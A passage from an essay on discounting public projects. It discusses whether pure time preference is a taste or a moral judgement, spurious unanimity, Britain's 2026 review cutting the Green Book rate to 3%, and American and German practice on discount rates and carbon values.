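Freeman and Groom assume that ethical disagreement is irreducible, which is reasonable if δ is a taste. But if there is a correct δ, ethical answers resemble forecasts in that each reliable, independent judge would reduce the planner's uncertainty, and the combined rate would fall less with the horizon. Forecasts of interest rates can eventually be compared with the actual rates, but nobody will ever observe the correct δ, so the planner can't measure how reliable the judges are or how many of them share the same mistake.

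### Agreement for opposite reasons

*Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler, 2004) describes two men who agree to fight a duel, although either can back down. Each man values winning at 1, not fighting at 0 and being killed at −5, so he should fight only if he thinks his chance of winning is above five in six, or about 83%. Both want to fight because each puts his own chance at 85% or more. At least one of them must be badly wrong, and the duel would not take place if they agreed on each man's chance of winning.

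Mongin calls this spurious unanimity, meaning that people share a preference for conflicting reasons. The ordinary Pareto principle would require the planner to prefer the duel. Gilboa and colleagues instead require the planner to follow unanimous preferences only when everyone agrees on the probabilities of the outcomes. They prove that the planner must then use one weighted sum of people's beliefs and another of their utilities. With equal weights, the planner gives each man an even chance of winning and values either man's death at −2, and so prefers no duel.

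This restriction doesn't remove every difficulty. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) objects that people may agree on probabilities while each has different private information, as in the urn example. It concludes that the planner may then have to follow a preference that everyone would abandon if they pooled what they knew. *Reservation of Judgment and Robust Collective Decisions* (2025) finds that when people consider a range of probabilities, a variant of the Pareto principle can be incompatible with respecting their tastes, even if everyone accepts the same range.

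Differences in taste seem less troubling than differences in judgement. Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler (2013), in *No-Betting-Pareto Dominance*, compare a trade in fruit with a bet on oil. If Alice prefers apples and Bob prefers bananas, both gain by swapping, and neither is mistaken. In the bet, Ann and Bill each stake a dollar, and Ann wins both dollars if oil costs more than $100 a barrel next year. Otherwise Bill wins them. Ann thinks the chance of that price is two thirds and Bill thinks it is one third, so each expects to finish with $1.33, although they have only two dollars between them.

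Such a case passes their test if there is at least one belief that everyone could share and still be in favour. The bet and the duel fail. An investment in a start-up can pass even if the founder puts the chance of success at 90% and the investor at 30%, because both would want the deal at either figure.

Mongin thinks unanimity can also be spurious when people agree on all the facts. Suppose everyone in a poor country knows that a bridge to its richer neighbour will destroy the traditional way of life and make poor people's lives more convenient. One group wants the old ways to disappear but doesn't want the poor to gain, because the poor might then demand more political power. Another group wants to help the poor but regrets losing the old ways. Both groups support the bridge, but Mongin argues that a planner can endorse it only by taking one group's reasons over the other's.

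### A coastal scheme

The same thing can happen when people disagree only about δ. Suppose a coastal scheme raises welfare by 65 units this year through new jobs, reduces it by 100 units in ten years when the harbour has to close, and raises it by 80 units in a hundred years by saving homes. This is the project that citizens with a δ of 1% and 5% both wanted and a planner at 3% rejected. The citizen at 5% supports it for the jobs, while the citizen at 1% supports it only because it saves the homes.

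If δ is a taste, their agreement is like the trade in fruit, at least for the two of them. But if δ is a judgement, the correct value may lie between theirs, and the scheme does more harm than good at any δ between about 1.2% and 4.2%. A planner who assigns a probability of more than about 44% to a δ of 3%, and splits the rest equally between 1% and 5%, should reject the scheme even though both citizens want it.

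The objection is weaker here than in the duel. No single estimate of the odds would make both men want to fight, but the scheme would be worthwhile whichever citizen's δ everyone adopted, so it passes the shared-belief test applied to values. Both citizens could be right about the scheme even though they disagree about δ, whereas one of the duellists must be wrong about whether to fight.

Still, the objection affects both Harsanyi's argument for adding up views and Jackson and Yariv's theorem, because each requires the planner to follow unanimous preferences whatever the reasons behind them. Jackson and Yariv's proof relies on projects like this one. A planner who regards δ as a judgement could keep a constant rate of 3%, reject the scheme and remain consistent over time. But the planner would overrule everyone, and would need better evidence for 3% than the fact that it lies between the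 citizens' values.

Agreement on the sea wall is more secure because its benefits exceed its costs at every discount rate from 1% to 4%. People who favour 1% and people who favour 4% would still be right to support it if the correct rate were somewhere in between.

The agreement between philosophers and economists on climate policy is less secure, because Nesje and colleagues found that the philosophers' lower δ and higher η roughly cancelled out. At 2% growth, the flood barrier is worth about $79,000 using the philosophers' median values and about $85,000 using the economists'. If the philosophers are right about δ and the economists about η, the discount rate is 2.1% and the barrier is worth $128,000. If it is the other way round, the rate is 3% and the barrier is worth $52,000. The two groups' similar answers therefore don't rule out much higher or lower values.

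### How people understand their own answers

Many experts defend their choice of δ with moral reasons, which other people can dispute. In the comments that Nesje and colleagues collected, one philosopher wrote that time had no moral significance in itself, and another thought it acceptable, and often required, to give more weight to people "nearer and dearer to us". One economist saw no reason to treat generations unequally. But another wanted to defer somewhat to individuals' own preferences, so that economist's figure may partly describe other people's tastes.

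Drupp and colleagues report that some economists wanted more participatory decision-making. This doesn't show that those economists regard δ as a taste, because a person can think δ has a correct value and still want the public to help choose it.

The economists were each comfortable recommending a range of discount rates. This may mean that they see several rates as legitimate, or that they are unsure which one is right. The survey had no question about whether a colleague with a different δ was making a mistake.

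Members of the public seem to discount the future less when they choose as citizens than when they choose as consumers. The annexes by Freeman and Groom cite two studies, including the forest experiment by Venmans and Groom, in which people gave much lower discount rates when deciding for society than people use in private choices. If people had one taste for earlier benefits, we would expect the two rates to be closer.

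Some economists think the planner should use the private answers anyway. Henderson and Bateman, whom Freeman and Groom quote, warn that a planner who ignores how people actually discount replaces evidence with a judgement about how they ought to. Freeman and Groom reply that choices about small private sums over hours, days or months measure the wrong thing for a government acting across generations. They are convincing about what to measure, but they don't show that people's answers as citizens are well considered. Those answers also depend on how researchers word the question, and people may sound more generous when a hypothetical choice requires no sacrifice from them.

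### Evidence that could help

The best comparison would have the same people make real choices for themselves and for strangers, with similar benefits and delays. The registered experiment on donated meals and clean water is designed to do this. If people discounted at similar rates in both cases, and those who were impatient for themselves were also impatient for strangers, δ would look more like a general taste. If people were impatient for themselves but impartial between strangers, a planner would have good reason not to use their private choices as evidence of what they think is right.

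Researchers could also test how people respond to reasons by asking them for a δ, explaining what it implies for saving and for people a century from now, presenting the main arguments on each side, and asking again several months later. Lasting changes that followed from the arguments would suggest that people were making judgements, especially if the order of the arguments made no difference. People who kept the same δ might have a fixed taste, or they might have already considered the arguments, so the researchers would need to ask for their reasons.

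It would also help to ask people whether they think those who disagree with them are mistaken, and to have experts exchange reasons before answering again. If the experts then agreed, that would be some evidence for the value they reached, provided they hadn't just deferred to the most famous among them. If supporters of 0% and 0.5% understood each other's arguments, still disagreed and could find no error on either side, a planner would have little reason to trust one group more than the other. Giving their views equal weight would then be reasonable, even if one view is wrong.

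## One official rate or several

Finance ministries have to publish guidance long before anyone gathers such evidence. When Britain reviewed its discount rate in 2026, Freeman and Groom listed two plausible values for δ, 0 and 0.5%. They still advised the Treasury to publish only a rate based on 0.5%, and to drop the test of how a very long-term project fares with δ at zero. American and German officials have sometimes published several figures for the same damage instead.

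### The British review

Critics complained that the Green Book, the Treasury's manual for appraising public spending, was bad at assessing projects meant to transform a region or an industry, whose benefits often arrive late. These complaints led ministers to commission an independent review of the discount rate in December 2025. Freeman and Groom, who wrote the review, explain in their technical annexes that the terms of reference gave them full authority over their report but left the Treasury free to reject its advice. They also had to reflect the range of academic opinion fairly.

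A survey invited recommendations from a wide range of people with an interest in the subject. Leading academics from several countries met in panels and gave further advice as the conclusions took shape. Officials from public bodies that use the manual formed observer groups and commented on the preliminary findings.

Most of the survey respondents wanted the Treasury to keep deriving its rate from social welfare rather than private returns. The respondents and the academic experts thought an η of 1 was too low, and Freeman and Groom raised it to 1.25, the middle of the range they considered likely for Britain. They had much less evidence for δ because good estimates of what people want for society as a whole are scarce. Some accounts of welfare also require δ to be zero and discuss fairness between generations separately. Freeman and Groom kept δ at 0.5%, citing expert opinion and the best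 evidence they could find. That is also the median among the economists surveyed in 2014.

Respondents could influence the decision but had no vote. Many respondents and many of the academics argued very strongly for different rates for projects with different risks. Freeman and Groom agreed in principle but recommended one standard adjustment for almost all projects, because Britain lacks good evidence on how risky each kind of public project is.

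### From 3.5% to 3%

The old rate of 3.5% consisted of 2.5% from the Ramsey rule and 1% for catastrophes and similar risks. The new rate comes from changing the Ramsey part step by step and then adding a risk adjustment of the same size:

| Step | Change, in percentage points | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Old rate before risk (δ = 0.5%, η = 1, g = 2%) | | 2.5% |
| Lower expected growth to 1.5% | −0.5 | 2% |
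| Raise η to 1.25 | +0.375 | 2.375% |
| Allow for rare disasters | −0.5 | 1.875% |
| Compare with bond yields, the survey and foreign practice | +0.125 | 2% |
| Add the risk of an average public project | +1 | 3% |

The adjustment for rare disasters covers the small chance of a very deep recession or worse. Like other uncertainty about growth, this chance lowers the rate.

Freeman and Groom treat the resulting 1.875% as one piece of evidence, because they regard the Ramsey rule as a simplification of what governments care about. They compared it with yields on inflation-protected British government bonds, which in June 2026 ranged from 1.7% for ten-year bonds to 2.2% for twenty- and thirty-year ones. Survey responses and much foreign guidance also pointed to about 2%.

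These sources happened to agree, which helps. In recent years bond yields had been much further from the official rate, partly because of quantitative easing, the large-scale purchase of bonds by the central bank. When the sources are far apart, the planner has to decide how much weight to give each one, and can't do that just by comparing them. Freeman and Groom would want an early review if yields stayed below zero for a sustained period.

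The last percentage point is for systematic risk, the tendency of a project's benefits to rise and fall with the economy. A new road carries more traffic in a boom, when people are richer and an extra pound matters less to them. Estimates of the right adjustment differ more than those of the risk-free rate. They are about 0.5% from welfare models, about 1% from survey responses, and 1.9% from financial markets, while foreign guidance is mostly between 0 and 2%. Freeman and Groom chose 1%, which is the same size as the old adjustment but has a new justification.

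Some projects do the most good when everything else is going badly, as vaccine stockpiles do in a pandemic. For these social insurance projects, the risk adjustment becomes −0.5% and the starting rate becomes 1.5%.

### Rates for later years

Like the old rates, the new ones fall with the horizon. Each rate in the table applies only to the years in its own row, so the discount for year 100 combines 30 years at the first rate, 45 at the second and 25 at the third.

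| Years ahead | Old rate | New standard rate | New rate for social insurance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 30 | 3.5% | 3% | 1.5% |
| 31 to 75 | 3% | 2.5% | 1% |
| 76 to 125 | 2.5% | 2.25% | 0.75% |
| Value today of a million dollars in 100 years | $50,800 | $77,800 | $339,000 |

The decline in the rate comes from uncertainty about growth, not from combining different values of δ. Freeman and Groom studied British consumption from 1830 to 2025 and found that ordinary ups and downs were too mild and too brief to make the rate fall much. It falls substantially only if growth might become persistently lower. Many survey respondents expected something like this, with growth dropping from 1.5% to 1% over the next century.

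The last column shows that classifying a project can matter more than choosing δ. Treating the flood barrier as social insurance would more than quadruple its value. An ordinary barrier probably wouldn't qualify for the lower rate, which is for projects that protect society as a whole against severe shocks, but its promoters will have a strong reason to argue that it does.

Beyond 125 years, Freeman and Groom would stop using a standard rate. If the right rate is 2.25%, using 2% overstates the value of a benefit by 8% after thirty years and by 63% after two hundred. As with the very largest projects, they recommend an explicit welfare analysis instead, in which officials model how well off people would be with and without the project.

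Present value and welfare analysis can give quite different answers. Suppose a failure at a nuclear site halved the consumption of the people living near it. A present value calculation would value each pound they lose as if they still had their original income. But each further pound they lose reduces their welfare by more than the last, and with η at 1.25 the full loss of welfare is about 50% larger than this calculation gives. A welfare analysis would count the larger loss, but it would still need a value for δ, so the moral question remains after 125 years.

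The Treasury announced the cut to 3% on 4 September 2026, as Parashuraman reported for Reuters, and the Chancellor, John Healey, confirmed it in the Budget the next month. According to the University of York (2026), where Freeman works, ministers accepted 15 of the review's 23 recommendations in full and five in part, and promised to review the rate every five years. The new headline rate doesn't by itself end the test at δ = 0, which is the subject of a separate recommendation.

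The cut gives more weight to hospitals, railways and nature reserves that will serve people decades from now. It comes from expecting less growth and taking disasters more seriously, and doesn't mean that the government has come to care more about those people. The government left δ unchanged, and the new η alone would have raised the rate.

### The case against testing δ at zero

Under the old guidance, officials appraising a very long-term project also had to calculate its value with δ at zero. This lowered the rates from 3.5%, 3% and 2.5% to 3%, 2.57% and 2.14%, and raised the value of the flood barrier from $50,800 to about $77,500. The new standard rates give almost the same value, $77,800, so dropping the test now would matter little to someone who wanted it only because it helped long-term projects. It would matter a good deal to someone who wanted it because δ = 0 may be correct,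 since taking half a point off the new rates raises the barrier's value to about $127,000.

Freeman and Groom argue that a discount rate should reflect only when a benefit arrives and how risky it is. In their view, a present value expresses the government's single best judgement of how much a project adds to social welfare. A planner can recalculate a project with lower growth to check what happens if a forecast is wrong. But recalculating it with a different δ changes the definition of success, so reporting both results would not give a single best judgement.

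Supporters of a single rate would also end the separate 1.5% rate for extra years of life. Officials would put a price on each year of life, let that price rise as incomes grow, and discount it at the same rate as everything else. If the price rises by 2% a year and the discount rate is 3.5%, years of life are still discounted at about 1.5% in effect. But the assumption about health would then be stated as a price, which other departments could see and question.

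A single rate also prevents one kind of waste. Suppose two schemes each cost £100 million and pay off in forty years, the first with £250 million and the second with £300 million. A minister free to choose between 2% and 3% could approve the first, worth £113 million at 2%, and reject the second, worth £92 million at 3%. For the same £100 million, the second would have given later people £50 million more. A minister who applied one rate to both would never choose the first over the second. This is the best argument for a single rate, and it applies equally to a rate based on δ = 0.

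Freeman and Groom want officials to set out a project's undiscounted costs and benefits over time instead of running the test, so that ministers can discuss fairness separately. Suppose a scheme brings a benefit of £100 million today and causes £1 billion of damage in a hundred years. At the new standard rates, the damage has a present value of £78 million, so the scheme's net value is +£22 million. If δ were zero, the damage would have a present value of £127 million and the net value would be −£27 million. A minister would learn from the test that the decision depends on δ, but under Freeman and Groom's proposal would instead see +£22 million beside a table showing a gain of £100 million now and a loss of £1 billion later.

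The table makes the loss hard to overlook, but it can mislead because it omits future incomes. If incomes grow by 1.5% a year, people a century from now will be more than four times as rich as people today. With η at 1.25, losing £1 billion would hurt them about as much as losing £156 million would hurt people now, even if δ is zero and there is no adjustment for risk. Ministers would need to see future incomes beside the undiscounted figures, but they would still have no guidance on how to weigh one generation's loss against another's gain.

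### What a single rate leaves out

Actuaries, who advise pension funds and insurers on costs that may arise decades later, have pressed this point. *Shaping the future under uncertainty*, an article from the IFoA, their British professional body, calls the review constructive but says questions remain about how the government assesses and weighs effects across generations. It also asks whether tools designed for small changes work for projects meant to transform society. Explicit welfare analysis partly addresses the second concern. The first remains, because a table of undiscounted effects shows which generations gain and lose but not how much weight to give each.

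Other critics accept a single rate but object to the value of δ used to set it. CETEx, a research centre on the economics of the low-carbon transition, agrees in its *Response to the UK Government review of discounting in the Green Book* (2026) that the Treasury should derive its rate from social welfare, but recommends setting δ at zero. Cerruti's *How should the UK Government be changing its approach to discounting* makes the moral case for zero, based on the impartiality between generations that Ramsey and Stern also defended. If the Treasury took this advice and changed nothing else, the Ramsey part of the rate would fall from 1.875% to 1.375%. Comparison with bond yields would then raise the rate back towards 2%, so the final rate might hardly reflect the change in moral view.

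A single published rate can hide a moral choice. The 2% rate is partly an ethical judgement, partly a forecast and partly a market price, and nobody who sees only the rate can tell how much each contributed. Freeman and Groom publish their inputs, and the annexes include about forty pages of comments from survey respondents. A determined reader can therefore trace the choice, but a minister reading a two-page summary of a new railway probably won't.

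The rate also looks more certain than it is. Freeman and Groom give plausible values of 0 or 0.5% for δ, 1 to 1.5 for η, 1% to 1.75% for growth and −1% to 0 for disasters. The formula gives a risk-free rate of 0 with all the lowest values and about 3.1% with all the highest. The flood barrier is worth its full million dollars at 0 and $46,000 at 3.1%. The inputs are unlikely to all lie at the same end of their ranges, and growth and disasters account for more of the spread than δ and η do. Dropping all tests of the discount rate, as Freeman and Groom recommend, would therefore hide factual uncertainty as well as moral disagreement. Their argument against testing δ doesn't apply to growth, which is a forecast.

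British officials value a tonne of carbon dioxide at the cost of meeting the government's emissions targets, not at the damage it will do. They publish a central value, with others 50% above and below it. This puts the moral choice in the targets rather than in the discount rate, where it would be harder to see. A politician who thinks the targets burden people alive today too heavily can argue against them in Parliament.

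### The American practice of using two rates

The US government has long required its agencies to calculate the costs and benefits of major regulations twice, at discount rates of 3% and 7%. The 3% rate, based on government bonds, suits a regulation that people pay for by consuming less. The 7% rate, based on company returns, suits one that mainly displaces investment. The gap between the rates therefore reflects uncertainty about whether a regulation reduces consumption or investment, not disagreement about δ. For effects on later generations, officials could add a third calculation at a rate below 3%.

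Two such different rates don't help much over long periods, because a benefit a century away is worth about 45 times as much at 3% as at 7%. In November 2023 the Biden administration replaced both with a rate of 2%, which declined for effects more than thirty years away. In January 2025 President Trump ordered officials to revoke this change and bring back the 2003 guidance, with its rates of 3% and 7%.

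US officials have published the social cost of carbon as a range, using several discount rates. In 2021 a group of federal agencies under the Biden administration put the damage from a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020 at $14 with a discount rate of 5%, $51 at 3% and $76 at 2.5%. Politicians and journalists mostly quoted the $51. The first Trump administration had counted only damage within the United States, which gave figures of about $7 at 3% and $1 at 7%. Both administrations published more than one figure, but each still chose the assumptions behind all of its figures.

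In 2023 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) published new estimates using three discount rates, each based on a different pair of values. The rates in the table apply to the near future and later change with economic growth.

| Discount rate | δ | η | Damage from a tonne of CO₂ emitted in 2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 0.01% | 1.02 | $340 |
| 2% | 0.2% | 1.24 | $190 |
| 2.5% | 0.46% | 1.42 | $120 |

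The EPA fitted these three pairs to evidence about interest rates rather than to moral positions, so a low δ always comes with a low η. No pair in the table resembles the views of the philosophers who combined a δ near zero with a higher η, or of someone with a δ of 2%. A range like this shows how much the cost depends on interest rates but leaves out much of the moral disagreement.

Using three rates was still useful later that year, when the EPA decided to limit methane leaks from oil and gas wells. The agency gave most prominence to the 2% rate, but the benefits exceeded the costs at all three. Officials could therefore show that the decision didn't depend on which rate was right. A planner who acts only where different values agree would use the same test. The estimates had little time to influence other rules, because in 2025 the White House told agencies to stop putting a money value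 on greenhouse gas emissions except where the law plainly required it.

### Two values of δ in Germany

The German Environment Agency, which advises the federal government, has published a range of carbon costs that explicitly reflects an ethical choice. For a tonne of carbon dioxide emitted in 2020, it recommended a cost of €195 with δ at 1% and €680 with δ at zero. It explained in plain terms that at 1%, damage to people thirty years from now counts for 74% as much as damage today, and damage to people sixty years from now for 55%, while at zero both count in full.

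The agency recommended the lower cost for general use and the higher one as a check on the result, but other officials have not always followed that order. In 2022 the officials who write the federal transport ministry's guidance revised its method for appraising tram and local rail schemes. They raised the value of a tonne from €149 to €670, which corresponds to the agency's figures for δ at zero. A scheme that would save 10,000 tonnes a year is now credited with €6.7 million a year in its appraisal, up from about €1.5 million.

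The German range shows the moral choice much more clearly than a single rate does, but it also leaves that choice to whoever uses the figures. If the transport ministry counts later generations in full and another ministry discounts their losses at 1%, the government may pay €600 to avoid a tonne of emissions from cars but refuse to pay €250 to avoid one from power stations. This is the same kind of waste as in the example of the two schemes, but on a national scale.

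A government can publish several figures without allowing this if it ranks every project at one rate and reports the result for δ = 0 only where that result would reverse the decision. For the scheme that does £1 billion of damage in a century, the minister would then see both net values, +£22 million and −£27 million, and a sentence explaining that the difference depends on whether later people's welfare counts in full. Most short-term projects would never need the second calculation. Promoters of long-term projects near the borderline would lobby for the more favourable figure, so the minister should have to publicly justify any departure from the standard rate and apply the same reasons to the next scheme.
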